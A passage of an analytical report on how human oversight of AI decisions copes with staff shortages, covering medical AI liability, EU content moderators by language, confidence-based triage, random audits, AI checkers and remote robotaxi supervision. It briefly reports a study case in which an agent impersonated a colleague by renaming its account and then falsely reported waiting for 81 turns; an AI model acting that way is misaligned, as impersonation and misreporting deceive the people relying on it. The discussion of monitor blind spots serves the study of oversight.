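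The argument from unmet need therefore seems strongest for screening, where a positive result from the AI leads to another test and people who test negative would otherwise have had no test. It is weaker when the AI's decision leads straight to a drug. It is weaker still where tight budgets cause the staff shortage, as they partly do in British radiology, because a government that accepts scans no person has read as better than a long wait has less reason to pay for the training posts that would shorten the wait.

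### Who is liable

Utah's agreement leaves patients free to sue if the AI harms them, but it protects the doctor whose name is on the prescription from professional discipline if that doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. Utah has therefore avoided making the doctor the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described, at least for licensing purposes.

Doctronic's public terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's AI office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers its AI, and Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that the company would take the risk. It is uncertain whether a court would hold the company to a doctor's standard of care. Michelle Mello, a professor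 of law and health policy, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled this, mostly because nobody has brought the question before them.

The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a patient harmed by a defective AI system will be able to claim against the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, but will still have to show that the defect caused the harm.

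AI may increase the legal risk for doctors who check its output. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, compared with 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. The participants read only a summary of the case, and a real jury might decide differently. Even so, radiologists who hear of the result have a reason to order another scan whenever the software flags something, which adds to the number of scans that someone has to read.

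## Content moderation staff, by language and by case

Content moderation is a good test of whether a shrinking workforce is what limits human oversight, because social media companies are dismissing reviewers while their software makes more decisions. Hospitals, by contrast, want more radiologists than they can find.

Content moderation means deciding which posts, videos and accounts may stay on a platform. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish a report every six months that includes their moderators' languages. A common template took effect in July 2025, but the reports are still hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems of format, consistency or completeness at all eight platforms it studied.

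### From a post to a human decision

Suppose a woman in Riga writes a Facebook comment in Latvian that calls her neighbour a crude name. Software estimates how likely the comment is to break a rule and can then remove it, leave it alone or send it to a reviewer. Reviewers see the most severe, fastest-spreading and most likely violations first, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

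The neighbour can also report the comment as illegal. The law lets a platform handle such reports automatically if it tells the sender, but Meta has people review all of them except duplicates.

If Facebook removes the comment, the woman gets a statement of reasons and can ask for a review. The law requires human involvement only at this review stage. If she loses, she can go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reversed 295 of 491 Facebook decisions. Meta reports that it implemented the outcome in 32% of disputes.

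Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and comments in the EU in those six months, 81% of them automatically. Software alone made 99% of spam removals and 94% of nudity removals, but only 49% of removals for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for threats and incitement. Nude pictures look much the same across the EU, but whether a crude name is a joke between friends depends on the language and often on the people. Moderators who speak the local language, such as Latvian, are therefore needed most for the rules that software enforces least.

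Facebook users complained about 2.25 million content removals, and the platform restored 786,000 items, equal to 35% of the complaints. Users also complained about 3.8 million account closures and got 862,000 accounts back. Across all platforms, users have appealed 165 million decisions since the law took effect and won 30% of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so these rates exaggerate how often platforms are wrong. The items Facebook restored equal 3.3% of all the items it removed, though some users with a good case surely never complained.

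Proper human review of Facebook's 6.1 million complaints about posts and accounts would take about 840 people. This assumes five minutes per complaint, or about 505,000 hours in total, and 600 hours of reviewing per person in half a year. Meta listed 7,932 reviewers for EU languages at the time, though many of the Spanish and Portuguese speakers also covered other continents.

It is unclear how much of this review people do. The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide. On X, the median complaint from Germany about a suspended account took about six minutes, according to X's report for April to September 2024. A person could decide a complaint that quickly only if the queue were almost empty.

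### Decisions per moderator in German and Latvian

No company in these reports gives the number of decisions each moderator makes in each language. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, points out that the database doesn't record language either. The table therefore uses substitutes for this figure.

For Meta, the table divides Facebook's 4.46 million non-automated removals in the EU among countries in proportion to their users, which gives about 17 removals per thousand users in six months. Germany and Austria together had 37.1 million users and Latvia had 1.1 million. For X, the table uses complaints about suspended accounts from the same countries.

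| Company and period | Language | Moderators | Decisions counted | Decisions per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, January–June 2025 | German | 635 | 628,000 removals (estimate) | 990 |
| Meta, January–June 2025 | Latvian | 3 | 18,600 removals (estimate) | 6,200 |
| X, April–September 2024 | German | 69 to 140 | 57,844 complaints | 410 to 840 |
| X, April–September 2024 | Latvian | 1 | 4,590 complaints | 4,590 |

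A Latvian-speaking moderator had about six times the workload of a German-speaking one at Meta, and between five and eleven times at X. With 600 hours for reviewing, Meta's Latvian reviewers would have had under six minutes per removal, even if they spent no time on posts they checked and left up, or on Instagram, which the same people cover.

The two companies' figures are not comparable. Meta's estimate assumes that Latvians break the rules as often as Germans and that reviewers in each language do all the manual removals, but about 4,600 other reviewers around the world handle material that can be judged without knowing the language, such as nudity. X's moderators work on posts from everywhere. X counts first and second languages separately, so the number of German speakers is a range. Many suspensions are for spam, which a moderator can often recognise without reading Latvian.

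The table omits TikTok and YouTube because their published figures fit it even less well. According to Trujillo and colleagues, YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators for the second half of 2025 without explaining what they do. TikTok announced 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025, while the trade publication Social Media Today gives 104 million for the first half of 2026. It seems more likely that TikTok changed what it counts than that the number of bad videos nearly quadrupled.

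The companies also define "automated" differently. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its decisions in the EU database as made without automation, even though it usually acted on posts the day they appeared. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs as fully automated, although their own reports described extensive automation. A ranking of platforms by their share of automated decisions would therefore mostly reflect differences in how they define the term.

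### Why small languages are harder to cover

A small language brings fewer cases, but the platform still needs about seven reviewers to cover it at all hours. Meta had three for Latvian, three for Estonian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. When one of the three Latvian reviewers goes on holiday, capacity falls by a third. Colleagues who speak only German can't take over her cases, so those cases also wait longer than they would in a shared queue.

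If the only Maltese-speaking reviewer removes a post and its author appeals, the appeal must go to the same person or to someone who needs a translation. Meta later restored 24.7% of the Maltese Facebook content its software had acted on, the highest rate of any EU language. It also restored 6.3% of such content in Irish, for which it listed no reviewer.

These rates are a poor guide to moderation quality. The Latvian rate was 10.2%, well below the German rate of 18.5%, but understaffing could lower the rate if nobody is available to notice mistakes.

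Waiting times at X also show no clear link to the number of moderators listed for each language. Complaints about action on a post took a median of about two weeks in Latvia, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands, compared with under five hours in France. X listed 67 moderators with French as their main language, one with Italian and none with Dutch, although it had 8.4 million users in the Netherlands. But a shortage of speakers does not explain the median of under three hours in Lithuania, where X listed no speaker, or the median of almost eight days in Germany.

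The Latvian think tank Providus sent platforms 21 test reports of hate speech, disinformation and incitement. BECID's *Digital Services Act Fails to Protect Baltic Users from Harmful Content* says that none led to action, but also mentions one removal on Facebook. Either way, the platforms left nearly all of the posts up. The test can't show whether Baltic users get worse treatment than Germans, because it was too small and Providus chose the posts.

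Language size does not fully explain moderator staffing. Polish is widely spoken, but Meta had one Polish reviewer for every 181,000 Facebook users in Poland, compared with one for every 58,000 in Germany and Austria and one for every 48,000 in Slovakia. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared staffing with the amount of content in each language on six platforms and reports that even Spanish and Portuguese, two of the world's largest languages, had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

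TikTok's staffing also suggests that a small population is not the main obstacle. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, lists 17 Estonian-speaking moderators at TikTok and 532 German-speaking ones. That is one for roughly every 80,000 people in Estonia and one for every 175,000 in Germany and Austria. But Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024.

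Meta would need 19 reviewers instead of three to staff Latvian as well as it staffs German. Sixteen more people is a modest number even in a country of fewer than two million. They would be harder to find if they had to move to a contractor's office abroad, accept its wages and look at disturbing material all day, but the employer controls most of these conditions.

### Cuts at TikTok and Meta

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%. The EU's working-age population is shrinking by less than 0.4% a year. At that rate, TikTok would have lost about 50 moderators in two years, but it lost more than 2,600. TikTok's software took over much of the work. It made 80% of removals of rule-breaking videos in 2024, according to TikTok (2024), and 94.1% of all removals in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today.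 TikTok added 64 moderators in the latest half-year, so the decline may have paused.

Some of the moderators who left spoke a language their platform still needs. In 2025 TikTok planned to close its trust and safety team in Berlin, about 150 people, and give the work to AI and outside contractors. The union ver.di called strikes that July to demand severance pay and longer notice. It argued that software can't judge context as well as trained German speakers. TikTok said it wanted to streamline its work and remained committed to safety.

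A month later, TikTok put several hundred moderation jobs in London at risk. It said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and that automated systems already removed over 85% of violating content. The Communication Workers Union accused TikTok of putting profit before safety and of announcing the cuts just before staff were due to vote on union recognition. TikTok denied that the vote was the reason. Some of the work was to move to other European offices, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of moderators.

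Meta has mostly used contractors, which makes its cuts less visible. In 2025 a contractor in Barcelona laid off about 2,000 people after Meta ended its contract. Meta said it had moved the work to other sites and that its reviewing would not suffer. Social Media Today reports that the number of Meta's EU moderators fell in 2026 from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between two reports, and suggests AI as a possible reason. Briefly's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*, a news summary, quotes a plan to replace much of the contract workforce with AI "over the next few years".

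European regulators have little power over the number of moderators. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, was asked in the European Parliament about changes at TikTok. She replied that the Digital Services Act sets no specific rules on moderation resources and allows automated moderation (Virkkunen, 2025, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*). Platforms must still enforce their rules diligently and handle complaints effectively. The Commission would therefore have to prove bad results, as with understaffed deployers under the AI Act.

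A labour shortage cannot explain these cuts. An employer short of German speakers would not dismiss 150 of them while they were striking to keep their jobs or get better terms. A tight labour market might encourage automation by making moderators expensive to replace, and the job seems to have high turnover. In X's 2024 report, about a third of moderators had been in their current role for less than a year, although some may simply have changed roles. But the companies cite efficiency as their reason and have not complained that nobody will do the work. Demography plays at most a small part here, probably smaller than in any other field with measurements.

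### Speed, quotas and mental health

Meta's report doesn't give the time reviewers spend on a decision, so the best evidence comes from researchers, reporters and moderators. Paul Barrett of New York University estimated in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) that Facebook's 15,000 moderators reviewed about three million items a day, or 200 each, which allows under two and a half minutes per item in an eight-hour shift. Moderators in Berlin told reporters they watched up to 1,000 TikTok videos a day, which leaves less than 30 seconds per video even without breaks.

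In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton described a Facebook contractor's office in Phoenix, Arizona, where managers audited a sample of each moderator's decisions every week. The target was 95% agreement with the auditor, and the office was reaching about 92%. This score measures consistency more than accuracy, because a moderator who correctly disagrees with the auditor loses points. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's reviewers got more than one in ten decisions wrong. Neither figure measures how much of the error came from speed.

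The harm to moderators is better documented than the effect of quotas. In 2020 Facebook, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), a survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues, found more distress among moderators who saw disturbing material more often. Supportive colleagues seemed to help. A survey can't prove that the material caused the distress, but a causal link would not be surprising.

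According to the available accounts, conditions have been worst where moderators are paid least. *Time* reported in 2022 that moderators in Nairobi, Kenya, earned as little as $1.50 an hour from the contractor Sama and had about 50 seconds for each Facebook post. More than 180 of them later sued Meta and its contractors. A Kenyan psychiatrist examined 144 and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them, with most cases severe. Because those examined were taking part in a lawsuit and there was no comparison group, the finding can't be used as a rate for moderators in general.

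Sama stopped moderating content in 2023, and Meta used other contractors. In 2025 *The Guardian* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found about 150 moderators working for one of them in Accra, Ghana. Pay was about £64 a month before bonuses, and workers described depression, insomnia and drug use. The contractor's owner, Teleperformance, said it offered strong psychological support and paid well above the local minimum wage.

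Workers in the Philippines have moderated content for longer. Adrian Chen reported in *Wired* in 2014 that a new moderator in the United States could earn more in an hour than an experienced one in the Philippines earned in a day. Contractors valued Filipinos' good English and familiarity with American culture.

Kenya, Ghana and the Philippines have young populations, so moderation offices there can draw on a large supply of workers. These offices help platforms cover English cheaply, and moderators in Nairobi also covered several African languages. They add almost no capacity in Latvian, because very few people in Accra or Manila speak it. Offshore moderation therefore adds capacity mostly in languages where companies already have the widest choice of staff.

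### Whether newer models outperform contractors

Companies argue that AI now does much of this work better than contractors. Meta, quoted in Briefly, said that early tests of language models were "promising" and that the models handle languages used by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages for its human teams. If the models are good in all those languages, small languages have the most to gain, because a model that can read Latvian is available at all hours, including holidays.

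Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. That is a worthwhile gain, but nudity is the easiest case for a system that doesn't know the language. The same report puts the precision of Facebook's enforcement, the share of its actions that were correct, at around 91% worldwide. It doesn't separate software from people, so it doesn't show how many of the incorrect actions each took.

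TikTok reports that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. At that rate, the roughly 98 million automated removals in the following half-year would include about 2.3 million mistakes. TikTok had earlier announced an accuracy of 99.2%, while the figure under the new EU template is 91.8%. These two figures presumably measure different things, because the software is unlikely to have become that much worse in six months.

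Accuracy can also be misleading because most posts break no rule. Facebook reported that its automated systems had 100% accuracy (rounded), 96% precision and 52% recall, meaning that they caught about half of what they should have. If 100 posts in 100,000 break a rule, software with these rates catches 52, misses 48 and wrongly removes two. With only 50 mistakes in 100,000, it is 99.95% accurate, but nearly half the bad posts are still up. YouTube's reported recall for users' videos and comments was 0.15%, so low that it probably reflects an odd definition.

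X's 2024 report comes closest to comparing software with people, because it lists appeals separately for each. The comparison below covers English posts whose reach X restricted for hateful conduct.

Users appealed 3.1% of the automated decisions and won 56.8% of those appeals, so X reversed about 1.8% of all automated decisions. For decisions by people, the figure was about 0.9%. In German, the figures were 3.6% for software and 1.4% for people. Software did better at suspending accounts for child sexual exploitation, where it can match known images. In English, X reversed about 0.5% of appealed automated suspensions and 3.5% of appealed suspensions by people. These comparisons are only suggestive, because software and people didn't handle the same posts and moderators may have been reluctant to overrule colleagues.

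*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025) had people and several AI models classify the same 1,500 videos by whether advertisers would want to appear beside them. People scored 0.98 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the best model scored 0.91. The people cost about 35 times as much. The models also made mistakes outside English, such as treating a Japanese discussion of caffeine addiction as drug content. The company behind the study sells this kind of screening, and it used careful reviewers rather than contractors with 30 seconds per video.

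Those models are well over a year old, and the best current ones would probably do better. They may well already beat a hurried contractor on ordinary English posts. No platform has published a test that would settle whether they also do so on Latvian insults. In such a test, a model and the platform's usual moderators would judge the same random sample, and independent speakers would mark both. That would require Latvian speakers with time to read carefully. Meta also trains its software on reviewers' decisions, so with three Latvian reviewers it has few people to teach the model or notice when it is wrong.

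## Reviewing fewer cases with the same staff

Meta's three Latvian-speaking reviewers can't read every comment the software removes, so the company has to choose which ones they see. Any organisation with too few reviewers can send people only the doubtful cases, have them check a random sample, let a second AI check the first, or put one person in charge of many machines. The imaginary insurer needed 69 people to check all of its million claims a year. Each of these methods could cut that number sharply, but reviewers would miss different mistakes with each one.

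### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Triage needs a score for each case, and the easiest one to get is the software's own confidence in its answer. The simplest deferral rule accepts the answer if the confidence reaches a set threshold and otherwise sends the case to a reviewer. A higher threshold sends more cases to people and usually makes the results more reliable:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

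Here c is the share of cases that skip review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of referred cases that are correct after review.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this rule on 16 AI systems. Each system gave an answer and a percentage confidence for 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers, most of whom work for the data company Scale AI, set each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The target was for 76% of answers to be correct after review. A system passed only if the researchers could be 95% confident that it met the target, so most that passed scored well above 76%.

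Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own but needed very different amounts of review.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Correct in the half of cases it was most confident about | 83.7% | 79.2% |
| Share of cases sent to a person | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that still meets the target | 67.7% | 80.5% |

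Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A buyer who compares only accuracy therefore can't tell how many reviewers a system will need. At these rates, the insurer would need about 21 people with Sonnet 5 and 27 with GPT-5.4. Both figures are probably too low, because referred cases tend to be harder and would take longer than five minutes each.

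No human reviewers took part in the test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that people would get 90% of referred cases right, which capped every system's overall accuracy at 90%. When they raised the accuracy target to 85%, every system had to send more than nine cases in ten to a person. The 90% assumption seems generous given how the doctors who checked AI-drafted messages performed. However, referral makes errors more common in the reviewer's queue, which should make them easier to catch.

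The main weakness of triage by confidence is that nobody sees the errors the software makes with high confidence. In 1,000 cases with Sonnet 5, the software would settle 704 alone and get about 114 of them wrong. Reviewers would get about 30 of the other 296 wrong. Roughly four-fifths of the remaining errors would be in cases that nobody had reviewed. Every system had this problem, with between 16% and 26% of answers wrong even in the half of cases where it was most confident.

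Some systems' confidence scores were barely usable. Google's Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the common faults of agents built on language models.

A 76% target is also far too low for most real decisions. Researchers at Princeton HAL, a project that evaluates AI agents, consider even 90% success unacceptable for full automation if the failures are unpredictable. They think moderate reliability may be enough where people review the output, but under this rule people review only part of it. The study is better evidence that software choice affects staffing than that any of these systems is ready to use.

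An organisation can also take into account how much harm an error would do. It would then refer a case if

p × d × H > k

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a reviewer would correct it, H is the cost of the error and k is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $4 and reviewers correct 80% of errors. A refused claim for $500 is worth reviewing if the chance of error is above 1%, but a refused claim for $50 only if it is above 10%. If the insurer can't hire, it can rank its claims by p × d × H and work down the list until the reviewers run out of hours.

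This rule requires the software to produce a real probability for p, whereas a plain threshold works as long as the score ranks cases in roughly the right order. The organisation also chooses H, and $50 may matter much more to the patient than to the insurer.

Triage does the least damage when low-risk cases still get some review, as they did in the MASAI trial. Similarly, the insurer's staff could spend 30 seconds on each high-confidence answer and ten minutes on each low-confidence one.

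### Checking a random sample

Reviewers can find errors the software made with high confidence only by checking high-confidence cases. Sampling these cases at random takes the least staff time of the methods that don't require guessing in advance where the errors are. The reviewer decides each sampled case afresh, ideally without seeing the software's answer, and then compares the two answers.

A modest random sample can show that errors are rare. Someone who checks 300 random cases and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. This follows from the 3 ÷ n rule, used earlier to show the limits of Utah's first 250 prescription checks. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this chance equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

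The formula doesn't include the total number of cases, so the same 300 checks bound the error rate at 1% whether the insurer decides ten thousand claims or ten million. The table shows what samples of different sizes with no errors would establish about the insurer's million claims, at five minutes per check.

| Random claims checked, no errors found | Reviewer hours | Error rate is probably below | Wrong decisions that could remain |
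|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 250 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 2,500 | 0.01% | 100 |

This lets oversight keep up when claims grow faster than an insurer could hire reviewers. If claims doubled every year, 25 hours of checking would still bound the error rate at 1%. But at the same error rate, the number of people affected by wrong decisions would double too. An insurer that wanted to allow no more than 100 wrong decisions a year would have to double its sample each time its claims doubled, just as if it were reviewing a fixed share of them.

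The 1% bound on the error rate holds only if auditors find no errors in the sample of 300. One error raises it to about 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. Auditors also miss some errors. If they catch only 80%, finding none in the sample supports a bound of 1.25%. The bound applies only to the software that produced the sampled decisions, so a major update requires a new sample.

Averages can hide a group for which the software works badly. A sample drawn from all posts together might include only one or two in Latvian. A platform that wanted the 1% bound separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages would need 300 checks per language, or 7,200 in total. The 300 in Latvian would take a Latvian speaker 25 hours, which is a modest amount of work even for a team of three.

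An audit does very little for a person whose case is outside the sample. If the insurer checks 300 claims in a million, a patient whose claim it wrongly refused has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of having her file checked. If her file isn't checked, the audit helps her only if it finds a pattern, such as the software misreading one clinic's forms, and the insurer then reviews its past decisions. Otherwise she has to appeal, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to do that.

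Audits complement triage because auditors can concentrate on the cases that triage leaves unread. Given Sonnet 5's results on patient records, a random sample of 30 unreviewed answers would contain about five errors, so a hospital would discover within an afternoon that its threshold was too low. Finding much rarer errors would take a much larger sample.

### A second AI as the first checker

A second AI can check every case and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose the insurer's software gets 5% of claims wrong, and a second system catches 80% of those errors but also flags 5% of the correct decisions. It would send 87,500 claims to people, enough work for about six reviewers instead of 69, and miss 10,000 errors. More than half of the flagged decisions would be correct, so reviewers might start approving them without reading them, much as nurses can come to ignore a monitor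 that keeps sounding.

An AI checker can do far better than a bored person, as an automated check did in Anthropic's coding experiment. But that task suited automation, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the checker didn't need to know much about the user.

Agents do less well at correcting one another during long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the task failed, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but the response never removed the error.

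Another reported failure shows how plain the evidence can be. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch each other's mistakes and finish the job. An AI model labelled the runs, and it may miss the same kinds of errors as the agents it was judging. Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent judge with access to the unused evidence could have caught most of the errors, but they didn't test one. If they are right, the insurer's checker should read the original claim and the policy, because a checker that reads only the first system's summary would miss whatever the summary left out.

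A checker that is itself one of the agents would miss some failures that occur outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the data, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

The biggest doubt about AI checkers is that they may make the same mistakes as the systems they check. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers to four-choice questions at random, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found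 that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves.

Those models are now old and the exact figures have surely changed, but the trend suggests that better models may be less useful as checks on one another. Suppose the insurer adds another checker that also catches 80% of errors. If the two checkers' mistakes were independent, the 10,000 unseen errors would fall to 2,000. If the new checker missed 60% of the errors the first one missed, 6,000 would remain. The insurer could find out which estimate is closer by having people audit a random sample of the claims that both checkers passed.

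### One person for many machines

Robots and vehicles allow a different kind of saving, because one person can help several of them in turn. Researchers on human–robot interaction, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, call the number of machines one person can handle the *fan-out*:

fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time per intervention) + 1

Suppose a driverless bus runs for 57 minutes on average before it needs three minutes of help. The fan-out, or the number of buses one person can oversee, is 57 ÷ 3 + 1 = 20.

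Twenty buses per supervisor is a ceiling, since the supervisor would be busy every minute even if requests for help came in perfect rotation. Real requests overlap. If they arrive at random, a simple queueing model gives an average wait for the supervisor of about nine minutes with 20 buses and about two minutes with ten. An operator therefore has to decide how long a stationary bus can wait, which depends on whether it has stopped at a kerb or on a level crossing.

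Japan has a strong reason to want each supervisor to monitor many self-driving buses. It was short of 21,000 bus drivers in 2024 and expects to be short of 36,000 by 2030, according to Adnkronos' *TOKYO REPORT* (2026). Operators must ensure remote monitoring to get approval for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions. If each supervisor monitored three buses, 12,000 people could do the work of the 36,000 missing drivers.

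Japan's actual ratios of vehicles to remote operators are still low. In 2021 the town of Eiheiji put one remote operator in charge of three slow electric carts. The country's first regular Level 4 bus route opened in Matsuyama in December 2024 with a safety attendant in the driver's seat, hands on knees, according to JTTRI, a transport research institute. A bus with an attendant and a remote monitor needs at least as many people as an ordinary one. The route's operator planned to run a city-centre loop with nobody in the driver's seat from March 2026.

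Remote supervision can at least move the job to where the workers are. *Level 4 Autonomous Bus Service to Start in Tokyo*, a 2024 news report, describes a plan to monitor a shuttle near Haneda Airport from a town in another prefecture. The shuttle was also due to start with an operator on board to guide passengers and deal with accidents.

Japanese officials seem cautious about setting a ratio of vehicles to staff. A draft checklist for Level 4 vehicles at airports, from Japan's transport ministry (国土交通省), requires at least two staff when the person monitoring several vehicles must also handle problems on site, which lets one keep watching while the other is out on the tarmac. The draft sets no staff number when someone else handles those problems, and the staffing rule doesn't limit how many vehicles one person may watch in either case.

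Mitsubishi Research Institute's *令和８年度 総務省 地域社会DX推進パッケージ事業 自動運転レベル４検証タイプ* (2026), a briefing on a government trial programme, reports that the previous year's trials showed the technology, including remote monitoring, to be workable to a degree, but that it was still unclear how to run such services and make them financially viable. The software company TIER IV, in a draft operating model for driverless buses from March 2026, proposes giving remote staff advance information about conditions on the route. That could allow each supervisor to oversee more buses if it lets them deal with an obstacle before the bus reaches it.

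American robotaxis (driverless taxis) already have a much higher ratio. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one person for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. Keeping 70 posts filled day and night would take about 510 employees if each worked 1,200 hours a year. China long required roughly one remote operator for every three robotaxis, according to a commentary on the website HumanProgress, and has since loosened the rule. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet would need about 7,300 employees.

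Waymo's staff answer requests for guidance from cars rather than watching a vehicle. They usually respond within seconds and then return to a shared pool. The car's software doesn't have to follow their advice. This is the deferral rule applied to driving, and it has the same weakness, because the software won't send a request when it assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

People can also give the wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven American companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate the fan-out or judge whether 70 people are enough.

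### When many machines need help at once

The fan-out formula assumes that machines need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

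Staffing can quickly become inadequate. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars are driving among traffic signals that have gone dark, and each drives for two minutes before it needs 30 seconds of help. The fan-out drops to 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or five cars per person. The company would need 160 people for that one area, more than twice the number Waymo has on duty for its whole fleet.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them due to ordinary traffic, and over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

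The city describes the same evening as much worse. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's records are incomplete, and officials accept that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

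The hotline matters because it was the back-up. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said the surge had delayed both its remote assistance and its answers to emergency workers. In a Stanford CIS commentary, a legal scholar points out that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Helping each car separately may therefore not clear a jam, because staff have to free the cars in the right order.

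Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. That seems fair, since the number of requests depends on how many cars are on the road, which Waymo controls. The robotaxi company Zoox wrote to Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if they are overloaded. Aurora (2026) told him that its driverless trucks pull over safely if nobody answers. This works well on a motorway but much less well in a street already full of stopped cars.

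Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they request confirmation less often. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars. Reducing the requests may well be the right fix, because the cars handled most dark signals correctly. But it relieves the overload by reducing human review, so a regulator could reasonably ask Waymo to audit a random sample of the junctions its cars now cross without requesting confirmation.

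### Reviewing each case or supervising the system

None of these methods has a person review every case, so whether they are lawful depends on which cases the law requires a person to review. If it requires review of each case, triage satisfies that duty only for the cases it refers to a person. If the insurer's software refuses a claim with high confidence and nobody looks at it, the refusal is a solely automated decision under the GDPR, even if people carefully review thousands of other claims. An audit has the same problem with every claim outside the sample. In Colorado, an employer can't rebut the presumption of AI influence on one applicant's rejection by showing that it properly reviewed another applicant's.

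A second AI doesn't count as a person under any of these laws. It can help a deployer decide which cases to send to people, but Colorado bars AI from assisting in the review that a rejected applicant requests. The EU's rule on biometric matches requires two people for each match, even if several models produce the same match.

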